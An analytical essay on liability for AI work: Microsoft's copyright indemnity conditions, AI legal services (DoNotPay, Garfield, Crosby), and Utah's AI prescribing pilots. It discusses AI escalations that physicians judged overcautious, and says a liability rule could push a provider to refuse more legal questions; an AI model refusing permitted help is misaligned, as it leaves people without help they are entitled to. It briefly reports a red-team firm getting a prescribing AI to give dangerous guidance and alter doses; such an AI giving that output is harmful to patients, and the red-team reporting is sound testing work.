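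Microsoft also changes the list. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a commentary by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that Microsoft updated it on March 20, 2026. By then it had a section on Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. A customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio loses the indemnity for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the safeguards there. A builder who switches to a cheaper model hosted elsewhere may therefore lose the indemnity.

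In June Microsoft deleted the sentence in its product terms that named Copilot Studio as a covered product, although the separate list still included it. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* doesn't mention the deletion. In August Microsoft reworded the fifth condition, which had named Azure OpenAI, to apply to any covered product with adjustable controls. SAMexpert points out that the condition therefore applies even to customers who never change the default settings.

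Customers generally get six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service, but a requirement for a new service or feature can apply at launch. A customer facing a claim may have to show which version of the requirements applied when its product generated the disputed text, so a dated report is more useful than an undated one.

### One claim against three customers

Suppose three companies each sell a writing assistant built on Azure OpenAI. A newspaper sues all three because their assistants reproduced most of an article. Each case costs $200,000 to defend and ends in a $300,000 judgment.

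The first company had run 2,000 prompts designed to draw out published articles. It found 15 copies, tightened the system instruction and tested again until the copying stopped. It kept the filters on and saved the report. If it also meets the other conditions, Microsoft pays the $500,000.

The second company used the same instruction and filters but never tested, so it has no report and Microsoft can refuse to pay. It can refuse even if a test would have missed this article, because the terms require the customer to adopt the safeguards whether or not a missing one caused the copying.

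The third company tested and kept its report, then switched off the protected-text filter because it sometimes blocked legitimate quotations. Microsoft can refuse this claim too. Customers must request Microsoft's approval before they modify such filters, but the list of safeguards contains no exception for customers with approval. Approval probably lets the company run its product without the filter but doesn't preserve the indemnity.

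A company can also lose cover while the filter is running. Azure offers an asynchronous filter, which can flag text as copied after the product has delivered it. Since May 2024, the commitment has excluded text flagged in this way.

### What a test report is worth before anyone sues

If each company has a 1-in-100 chance of such a claim each year, the indemnity is worth $5,000 a year to it. A $2,000 evaluation is therefore worth buying even if it finds nothing, because the company has no cover without the report. Under ordinary liability, a company gains from testing only through the errors it prevents, but here it also keeps its right to payment, provided it tests before it is sued.

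But the indemnity depends much more on having a report than on how good the report is. Suppose a $3,000 evaluation would halve the chance of a claim. The extra $1,000 would save $2,500 a year in expected losses, but Microsoft would get the saving, so the customer buys the $2,000 evaluation. This is moral hazard, and the testing condition only partly corrects it, because Microsoft requires the report only once there is a claim and the terms offer no reward for a better one.

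A report can also hurt the company that wrote it if it records repeated copying that the company didn't fix. Such a report shows that the company didn't meet the testing requirement and helps prove that it knew its output was likely to infringe. This gives the company a good reason to fix any copying it finds, but also a reason to choose test prompts that are unlikely to reveal it.

### Good practice or grounds for refusal

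The more favorable reading is that Microsoft is spreading a useful practice. It supplies the filters, a sample instruction and guidance on testing, so a small company without safety staff can do a reasonable job cheaply. *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024) describes the protected-material filter as a response to customers' worries about infringement claims. Running the filter also protects authors.

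A less favorable reading is that the conditions give Microsoft many ways to refuse coverage, because the customer has to demonstrate compliance with every one of them. Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, doubted the promise's practical value within days of its announcement. Berry (2025), in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft’s AI Services*, concluded that most customers are unlikely ever to be able to use the protection, because it requires governance and staff education as well as technology.

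Berry's conclusion seems too pessimistic for ordinary Copilot users, because the fifth condition requires nothing of customers where Microsoft sets the safety systems itself. The conclusion is more plausible for companies that build their own products, since they have to keep settings and test records in order for years. The terms don't show how often, in practice, Microsoft would refuse a claim over a minor lapse. Microsoft could make the favorable reading much more convincing by promising to refuse claims only when the missing safeguard contributed to the copying.

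Under either reading, the required test is narrow. A shop's customer-service agent could pass it and still tell every buyer about a refund rule that doesn't exist. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* called for customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behavior and to provide meaningful human oversight, as appropriate to the circumstances. But under the product terms, Microsoft can respond to a breach of the code by restricting access to the service. The five conditions don't include a report on that broader testing.

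### The other model providers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also indemnify business customers against intellectual-property claims. Anthropic's indemnity covers only authorised use, so a customer who breaks the usage rules risks losing protection. Microsoft goes well beyond such a condition by requiring a written test report.

Whether an indemnity is capped matters more than differences in scope. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, reports that OpenAI's liability cap of twelve months' fees does not apply to its indemnities, and that people using the free and Plus versions of ChatGPT get no indemnity. If the invoice-checking provider bought its model from OpenAI and met the terms, OpenAI could owe it $500,000 for a copyright claim but at most $12,000 for the payment to the fraudster.

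### Why copyright and not mistakes

The usual explanation for this difference is who controls the risk. Customers can't inspect the training data or remove a newspaper's articles from it, but they decide what an agent may access. However, Microsoft indemnifies output from models that OpenAI trained, so it doesn't fully control the source of the copyright risk either. Model providers also have a good deal of control over how often their models make mistakes.

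Frequency and predictability explain more of why a provider would cover copyright claims but not ordinary mistakes. A copyright claim requires an owner who finds the copied passage and thinks it worth suing over, whereas ordinary mistakes happen every day. If the invoice agents get 1% of 10,000 monthly invoices wrong and each mistake costs $50, the losses come to $60,000 a year, five times what the model provider earns from the account. To cover them, the provider would have to add 50 cents to its price of ten cents per invoice.

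That price would also be wrong for most other customers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. In their simulated portfolio, prices based on the product alone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices that also took account of the customer and the agent's recorded actions. The team wrote the rules that determine the simulated losses, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real customers. But a single price would still make customers with little at stake subsidise those with a lot at stake.

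Bargaining power also matters. Fear of copyright suits threatened sales, and Microsoft said its November 2023 extension responded to customers' concerns. The promise was also easy to add, since Microsoft (2024) says it has defended customers against intellectual-property claims for decades. Buyers have pressed much less hard for cover against wrong actions.

Microsoft treats such losses differently in its other terms. Since August 2026, under its default consulting terms, it has supplied everything its consultants leave behind "as is", even when the customer paid for it. SAMexpert gives the example of an agent that Microsoft helps to build. Microsoft still promises professional work, and will redo it or refund the price if the customer complains within 90 days, but it doesn't warrant the agent itself.

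Microsoft reverses the indemnity for uses where a failure could kill or injure someone or damage property or the environment. The customer must cover Microsoft's losses from any resulting claim, including a claim that Microsoft was negligent, and no liability cap applies.

### An indemnity for what agents do

Standard terms in 2026 did not extend the copyright indemnity model to agents' actions. Microsoft made customers solely responsible for any agent they created with its AI services, and OpenAI and Google also held customers responsible for agents' actions.

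Mayer Brown's proposed indemnity for agents that exceed their authority could include conditions like Microsoft's. Before launch, the furniture maker would restrict its invoice agent's permissions, test the agent on altered bank details and keep the results. If the agent later changed a supplier's account without authority and the supplier sued, the provider would pay.

Such a promise would be harder to administer than the copyright one. A court can compare a copied article with the original, but whether an agent exceeded its authority depends on the customer's instructions and what the agent could reasonably infer from them. Xu and colleagues argue that losses become predictable enough to insure only when an agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a record of comparable work. An agent that only matches invoices could meet that standard, but a general assistant with access to a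 company's email and bank account could not.

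## AI law firms, legal chatbots and a consultant's refund

Model providers can sell their output "as is", but solicitors have much less freedom to do so. If a solicitor's advice is incompetent, the client can sue for negligence, the regulator can discipline the solicitor, and in England the firm must have insurance to cover such claims. Customers who buy legal documents from a company's chatbot may have none of these protections, even when the documents look much the same as a solicitor's.

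Three companies that use AI to do legal work have very different duties. DoNotPay, which isn't a law firm, sold letters and court forms to American consumers by subscription. Garfield is a regulated English law firm that recovers small debts. Crosby is an American law firm that reviews commercial contracts. All three charge by the month or by the document rather than by the hour, so a customer can learn very little from the price about who will pay for a mistake.

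### A robot lawyer that no lawyer tested

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and charged subscribers $36 every two months. They could ask it for demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders or small-claims lawsuits. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, finalised a settlement with the company over its advertising. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint*, so they remain unproven.

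According to the FTC, DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality or accuracy of most of its legal documents and advice, and the company had never hired lawyers to do so. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about what happened. If she added anything else, the chatbot gave a stock reply about updating her settings. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Subscribers complained that the service didn't ask for facts relevant to their contract claims and generated unusable documents. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address.

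DoNotPay's terms of service promised much less than its advertisements. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) quotes a clause in which the company told anyone who needed advice on a specific problem to consult a licensed attorney. A subscriber who lost a good claim because of a bad letter would probably have struggled to recover the money from DoNotPay.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service works like a human lawyer, or like any other professional, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This evidence must be tests, studies or similar work based on the expertise of people in the field, and qualified people must produce it objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts. DoNotPay must keep any test or complaint that contradicts such a claim for five years after it last runs the advertisement,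 and the FTC can demand to see those records. The order, which lasts 20 years, also required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

This standard is much more demanding than the one in Microsoft's copyright commitment, which lets customers test their own products by almost any method. But it applies to DoNotPay's advertising, not its product. The company can comply by testing its letters against a lawyer's work or by dropping the comparison with lawyers, which costs almost nothing. The $193,000 payment was also small, equal to a year's fees from fewer than 900 subscribers at $36 every two months.

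The DoNotPay order may not last its full term. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a similar order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC found that the alleged facts broke no law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The White House has directed the FTC to review all its final orders for such burdens. The agency does not appear to have changed the DoNotPay order.

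### What Garfield's regulator asked for

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the English small claims court. A client uploads an invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts letters and, if necessary, the documents for a court case. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* lists the prices as £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a lawsuit.

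The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, spent eight months examining Garfield before authorising it in 2025. The SRA asked for reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also checked how the firm limited its AI system. The system cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and it takes a step only after the client approves. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that Garfield doesn't advise on the merits of a case.

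Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Garfield must also carry a minimum level of insurance. Under the SRA's minimum terms, an insurer may exclude only matters on a fixed list, so it can't add its own exclusion for AI mistakes. The insurance protects clients even if the firm has little money.

The SRA's announcement sets out processes rather than a maximum error rate. The firm's founder, the litigator Philip Young, told Legal Futures that he and his co-founder had spent two years building and testing the system. He planned to monitor every document during a gradual launch, then check only a sample chosen by risk.

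By early 2026 Young was still checking every document. Goodman, who writes about legal technology for the Law Society Gazette, quotes him as saying that this was partly because of the rules. Garfield had also built an automatic checker that Young described as 99% correct, and he expected it to eventually take over checking letters that fall outside the regulated work. As with the invoices, that figure means little unless we know how many of the documents were bad.

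Young's checking is thorough but hard to sustain at these prices. One English firm charges £225 an hour for a trainee, and at that rate two minutes of checking costs £7.50, the same as the letter. The duty to supervise therefore gives Garfield a commercial reason to develop better automatic tests, provided the SRA eventually lets it rely on them.

By July 2026 Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to its own figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026). That month Garfield announced its first court victory, in a dispute over £7,000 owed to a freelance consultant. Garfield had prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a barrister argued the case. The victory is encouraging, but the case depended on an oral agreement, and one judgment can't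 show how Garfield's documents compare with a solicitor's.

### Testing as evidence of competence

A client who sues a professional for negligence has to show that the work fell below the profession's standard and caused a loss. The law firm Epstein Becker Green contrasts this with product liability, which depends mainly on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. If courts treat AI legal work as a service, they will examine how the people behind it behaved.

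A firm's test records then become evidence of whether it was reasonable to rely on an AI agent. Suppose an agent drafting debt claims for a law firm names the wrong company as the debtor. The client's lawyer will ask why a competent solicitor would rely on the agent at all. The firm has a reasonable answer if its lawyers marked 500 of the agent's drafts, recorded the mistakes and kept checking a sample after launch. Without records, it has to defend its reliance on little more than the agent's reputation.

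However, good test results won't excuse every mistake. A solicitor who misses a filing deadline will usually be negligent no matter how good her record is, and the same would probably be true of a firm whose agent misses one. Test results help most where competent lawyers could disagree, or where the dispute is about whether the firm supervised its agent properly.

Courts also tend to judge care by what the rest of the profession does. Amir and colleagues draw on earlier legal scholarship to argue that this creates a bias against innovation. If most firms have a lawyer read every AI draft, a firm that reads only a sample takes a legal risk, even if its sampling and automatic checks catch more errors. The same way of judging care could later favor testing, because a firm that doesn't measure its agents' errors will look careless once most others do.

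Lawyers also face penalties that don't depend on a client proving a loss. Slaughter and May describe two English examples. In *Munir*, an immigration tribunal warned that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to be referred to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. In *Cork v Smith*, the large firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the regulator after misleading the High Court with results from an AI search. These cases give firms a strong reason to check citations, because an opponent or a judge can look one up in minutes, but less reason to check whether the agent chose the best argument, because nobody can verify that by looking it up.

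Insurers make a similar distinction. Independent Agent's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* reports that the vast majority of American law firms' policies contain no express AI exclusion, and underwriters say they will cover AI-related claims if the firm used AI appropriately. But if a firm files a brief citing six invented cases that it never checked, an insurer might question whether it provided a legal service at all. *AI risk in law firms*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, adds that application forms have begun to include questions about AI policies, training and controls. An insurer can learn from a form whether a firm has a supervision policy much more easily than how often the firm's AI agents are wrong.

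### Work that clients can't judge

In 2025 a British television documentary had Garfield and a trainee solicitor prepare the same court papers for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and charged £1,080 including tax. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor compared the two sets without knowing who had written which. She preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and said a judge would have to ask quite a few questions about Garfield's. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, the builder said he would definitely choose the AI because of the price.

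He may well be right. Garfield saves him £960, so on a £4,500 claim it's the better choice unless its weaker papers cut his chance of winning by more than about 21 percentage points. But he has no way to tell whether they cut it by 5 points or 30. The supervisor could make a better guess, because she knows what judges ask for.

Economists call such work a credence good because the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. If the builder loses, he won't know whether the papers, the facts or the judge were to blame, and even if he wins, he won't know whether better papers would have won him more. Mistakes in a commercial contract may stay hidden for longer, because people might not read the faulty clause until there is a dispute.

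Garfield's success makes some errors harder to detect. Young says that letters before action lead to payment or another resolution 70% to 80% of the time, and that only about 2% to 5% of claims are defended. Judges therefore examine few of the documents closely. Avoiding court is good for clients who want their money quickly, but if a letter demanded less than the client was owed, the debtor would also pay, perhaps faster, and the letter would count as a success.

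Amir and colleagues argue that this weakens the market's pressure on providers, because a provider gains little from being reliable if customers can't tell reliable services from unreliable ones. They compare this to the used-car market, where sellers have little reason to offer good cars to buyers who can't recognise them. When a service works for most people, severe losses among the rest can also go unnoticed.

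Their example is Joe, whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe would probably give up, but a $10 AI service makes the claim worth pursuing. If the service gives him a 60% chance of winning, he gains $20 on average after paying for it. If there is also a 2% chance that the service invents a case and the court orders Joe to pay $2,000, he loses $20 on average, and he can't weigh that risk if he doesn't know about it. American courts have penalised people without lawyers for citing invented cases.

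Even large clients may miss errors in expert work. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department accepted and published the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book, attributed to a law professor he knew of. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

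Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. It repaid the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$100,000. The department said the report's recommendations still stood, and officials said future contracts might include stricter terms on AI.

The refund covered part of the price, not any harm from relying on the report, but it was still large enough to justify checking the references. Checking 150 references at five minutes each and A$300 an hour would cost A$3,750. With a refund of nearly A$100,000 at stake, a 5% chance of discovery would make the check worthwhile, even without counting the embarrassment. But Rudge found the kind of mistakes that an informed reader can prove. If the AI had weighed real evidence badly, Deloitte would probably have kept its whole fee. Requiring consultants to disclose their use of AI would help clients decide which reports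 to examine more closely, but somebody competent would still have to examine them.

### Crosby's plan to insure its agents

Crosby reviews and marks up commercial contracts, charges by the document and usually returns its work within an hour, according to LexisNexis (2025). Its in-house lawyers take on direct liability for the work, as its investor Lux Capital explains in *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billable Hour for Laywers*.

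In July 2026 Crosby's chief executive, Ryan Daniels, announced that the company would take out professional liability insurance for its agents so that they could do legal work autonomously. Lawyers still reviewed every output at the time, but Daniels argued that agents had improved so much in the previous few months that this clearly wouldn't be necessary in future. Crosby would spend the following months defining tests with auditors and talking to bar associations, state regulators and insurers.

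Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby to Insure Its Agents for Legal Liability* (2026) explains why sending an agent's work directly to clients calls for new insurance. When an experienced lawyer checks everything, the lawyer and the firm are responsible, and the agent needs no special cover. If the work goes to the client unchecked, the agent is in effect doing a lawyer's job and needs cover as a lawyer would. This is more than a formality because American insurers' willingness to pay for AI errors currently depends on proper supervision.

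The plan could make testing much more important. An insurer has few past claims from unsupervised legal agents to base a price on, so it would probably want test results before offering cover. Crosby would then have to produce those results to stop paying for review.

Jake Sendar, whose company Walton makes an AI system for autonomous legal transactions, objects that Crosby would end up selling software with insurance. Sendar thinks firms like Crosby appeal to clients because they combine AI's efficiency with the judgement and accountability of experienced professionals, so some human involvement has to remain essential. Goodman, who reports the objection, adds that unsupervised AI output wouldn't meet the professional and regulatory requirements for legal advice. Daniels himself argued in an interview for Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered* that Crosby remains a law firm at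 its core.

Software with insurance would still be better for customers than most software sold today, which comes with almost no cover for mistakes. Sendar's point about judgement is harder to answer, because insurance pays after an error, while a good lawyer might notice beforehand that the client is signing the wrong kind of contract. It is uncertain how often lawyers do this when they return contracts within an hour, and Amir and colleagues warn that people who review large volumes of AI work may become complacent. Crosby could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its lawyers change an agent's work and how often the change matters.

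Using the cost of insurance to decide when review is unnecessary also has a problem. Suppose a firm's agents handle 10,000 contracts a year and make a harmful error in 1% of them, and each error costs the client $20,000. Clients lose $2 million a year. Lawyers could review every contract for $60 each, or $600,000 in total, and catch 80% of the errors. The review is worth doing because it would save clients $1.6 million.

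But if only one error in five leads to a claim, the review prevents just $320,000 in claims. Because an insurer pays for claims and not for errors, an accurately priced policy would cost only about that much more if it covered unreviewed work. The firm would save $280,000 a year by dropping the review, and its clients would lose $1.6 million, most of it without knowing. To prevent this, clients would need a firm to keep having lawyers reread a random sample of its work, and to use the errors they found to decide whether to drop the full review.

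Crosby named no insurer when it announced the plan, and it does not appear to have announced a policy or a regulator's approval since. Its work has also become riskier to leave unchecked. The Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding* puts the value of the contracts it has negotiated at just over $1 billion and mentions experiments with voice agents that negotiate for clients. A concession that an agent makes on the phone is harder to undo than a mistake in a draft, which a lawyer can correct before it goes out.

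### Suing the company behind the chatbot

Many people get legal help from a general chatbot without paying a law firm or a legal-technology company. On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green's description of the complaint, Nippon accuses OpenAI of interference with a contract (wrongfully causing someone to break it), abuse of process (using court procedures for an improper purpose) and practising law without a licence. Nippon points out that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the test that many states set for new lawyers, but has no licence in any state.

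Because Nippon wasn't the person using ChatGPT, OpenAI can't simply rely on the liability cap in that person's terms. It can argue that ChatGPT is a tool and that the person who filed the documents was the one who acted. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan used similar reasoning in February 2026, describing generative AI programs as "tools, not persons". But that ruling decided whether a litigant had to hand over drafts written with ChatGPT, not who is liable for bad advice. Nippon's lawsuit was still at an early stage in April, and the court hadn't yet decided whether a general model, or the company that runs it, can practise law.

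The three claims would reward different behavior. If OpenAI were liable for practising without a licence, improving its legal answers wouldn't reduce its liability, because good answers would be unlicensed too. OpenAI's safest response would be to refuse more legal questions, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose a useful source of help.

DoNotPay's history suggests the same thing. In June 2023 the State Bar of California sent it a notice to stop practising law without a licence. According to the FTC, DoNotPay replied that it had removed the products that let consumers generate legal documents, not that it had tested them.

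A negligence claim would give OpenAI a better reason to test, because the company could defend itself by showing it had taken care. Epstein Becker Green think courts may eventually ask whether AI providers used a professional level of care in designing, deploying and maintaining their services. Nippon hasn't argued its case mainly as negligence. A model provider also can't easily meet a separate professional standard for every kind of work its customers might attempt.

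### Insurance instead of a lawyer's review

Amir and colleagues propose insurance as an alternative to lawsuits and to having a lawyer read every document. Paying for that review would make cheap legal help expensive again, and customers who turned to AI because they lacked money and expertise would need both to sue. Many providers are also judgment-proof, because they are young companies that could never pay for a mistake repeated across thousands of users.

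Under their proposal, a provider would buy liability insurance before offering its service. A customer harmed by bad advice would claim directly from the insurer through a simple process, without proving fault in court. If an error got a $5,000 small claim dismissed, the insurer might pay the customer the full $5,000 and collect the provider's share, a $1,000 deductible. The customer would be paid even if the provider didn't have $5,000.

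The insurer would set a maximum error rate for each kind of work, such as document review or legal research. It would check performance through automated audits, random samples, complaints and claims, and could raise the premium or demand corrections when a service did badly. Cover would begin with errors that are easy to identify and value, such as missed deadlines, and might later extend to strategic advice.

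The random samples are the most valuable part because they could reveal mistakes that customers never notice. Competent lawyers would have to mark at least some of the work, but this would cost much less than reviewing everything. A sample of 500 documents costs the same to read whether the service produces 10,000 a year or a million.

The deductible alone gives the provider a fairly weak incentive. In the example, the provider bears 20% of the loss, well below the 60% that made testing worthwhile in the earlier calculation. The premium would have to supply the rest of the incentive by rising quickly when errors increased.

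A large repeated mistake would also bring back the original problem. If one faulty rule got 5,000 claims of $5,000 each dismissed, the customers would lose $25 million and the provider would owe $5 million in deductibles, which a start-up worth $2 million couldn't pay. The customers would still get their money if the insurer had promised to pay them regardless, but the insurer would bear the unpaid deductibles and need to price that risk in advance.

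Deciding what to pay is also harder than the example suggests. A $5,000 claim with a 40% chance of success is worth about $2,000 before costs. If the insurer pays the full $5,000 whenever an error gets a claim dismissed, a customer with a weak case is better off with bad advice than good. If it pays only $2,000, someone has to estimate the customer's chance of winning, which brings back much of the legal argument the scheme was supposed to avoid.

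Amir and colleagues suggest that providers might buy the insurance because the law requires it, because they fear lawsuits or because it attracts customers. They don't take a position on whether the law should require it. Fear of lawsuits will do little to persuade companies with the fewest assets, since they have the least to lose. Attracting customers is a more plausible motive, because a customer who can't judge a legal letter can still check whether an insurer will pay if the letter is wrong.

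## AI prescribing in Utah

A company that wants AI to do a licensed professional's work in Utah can ask the state to stop enforcing the rule that forbids it. The state attaches conditions, which for medical services include having physicians check the AI's early decisions. Patients can still sue. The company therefore has one incentive from the permit, which requires testing, and another from ordinary liability, which makes mistakes expensive but doesn't require testing.

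Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Nolla Health's AI goes further, because it diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions.

### A rule set aside for one company

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office signs regulatory mitigation agreements together with the agency that enforces the relevant rule, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months. The office can extend an agreement or end it at any time. It uses the results to decide whether to recommend changing the law.

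Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals without a licence, and not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. These promises hold only while Doctronic follows the agreed procedure, and they don't limit anyone's right to sue the company. Doctronic must also cover the two agencies' losses from any claims over the pilot.

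### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The agreement lists 192 drugs. A mistaken renewal would do almost no harm with some of them and could kill with others.

| Type of drug | Examples |
|---|---|
| Heart and blood pressure | Amlodipine, lisinopril, atorvastatin |
| Blood clots | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel |
| Diabetes, thyroid and bones | Metformin, levothyroxine, alendronate |
| Mental health and the brain | Sertraline, fluoxetine, donepezil |
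| Pain, allergy and asthma | Ibuprofen, cetirizine, albuterol |
| Digestion and nutrition | Omeprazole, folic acid, vitamin E |
| Women's health | Contraceptive pills, estradiol |
| Men's health | Tamsulosin, finasteride, sildenafil |
| Eyes | Latanoprost, timolol |

The list contains no controlled substances, and the state later removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose.

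A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. Doctronic compares the label with the latest prescription on record, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The AI must pass the case to a physician if the recorded dose differs, the information conflicts, the case falls outside medical guidelines, or her condition suggests the drug is causing a problem. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

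Under the original agreement, physicians would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every decision after it was made, and after that they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Before that change, 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills could have qualified the AI to renew antidepressants without a physician's prior approval.

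### Agreement with Doctronic's own physicians

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

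Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure, reporting that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the approved cases might also have produced objections.

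The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the renewal could look fine to both the AI and the reviewer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record, which would help catch such omissions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists better record requirements and outside validation of the data among the improvements to the pilot.

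After about three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and no disagreement between the AI and a physician rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

Before launch, Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That evidence was less relevant because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

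MedCity News (2026) reports that Mindgard, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, got Doctronic's AI to give dangerous medical guidance and alter doses. Doctronic and the state responded that the prescribing system has stricter safeguards than the one Mindgard tested. The state concluded that those safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but that conclusion applies less to people who deliberately try to get a drug they shouldn't have.

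### What an error-free run can show

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026 and costs patients from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state describes a stricter process, in which two physicians approve each early prescription, reviews loosen only after at least 95% agreement, and a later monthly audit covers at least 10%.

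Suppose the physicians review 500 decisions and find no serious error. If a share p of all decisions contained one, the chance of n error-free decisions in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 500 decisions the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. At 100,000 prescriptions, the clean run is therefore still compatible with about 600 serious errors.

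| Reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors possible in 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first stage) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two stages) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number may be far lower, even zero. Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on the drug. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. Most of its mistakes would probably mean irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for blood thinners.

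The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound from 500 clean reviews rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. The error rate for any one drug could also be much higher than the bound for all drugs together. If only 10 of 250 clean renewals were for rivaroxaban, its error rate could still be as high as 26%.

Changes to the AI weaken the evidence further. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many escalations overcautious. This would spare patients needless waits, but the reviews so far covered a more cautious system, so a tuned version should go through full review again.

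The later samples can reveal a high error rate fairly quickly, even though a 10% audit misses nine errors in ten. If Nolla's AI made serious errors in 0.6% of prescriptions, the audit would include its first serious error after about 1,700 prescriptions on average, by which time about ten patients would have received a bad prescription. To look for rare errors, Nolla could also test the AI on several thousand invented patients, each with a reason not to prescribe. Like planting altered bank details among the invoices, this would test the AI without harming anyone.

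### Who pays for a harmful renewal

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews rivaroxaban for a man whose kidney function has fallen sharply since his last check-up. The drug builds up in his blood, he bleeds badly, and his losses come to $500,000. He could sue Doctronic, the physician named on the prescription and perhaps the pharmacy.

In the first stage, a physician has read and approved the renewal, so the patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim, arguing that a competent physician would have asked for a kidney test. In the later stages, a physician's name is still on the prescription, but it is possible that nobody read it before the patient took the drug. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts have not worked out the AI company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

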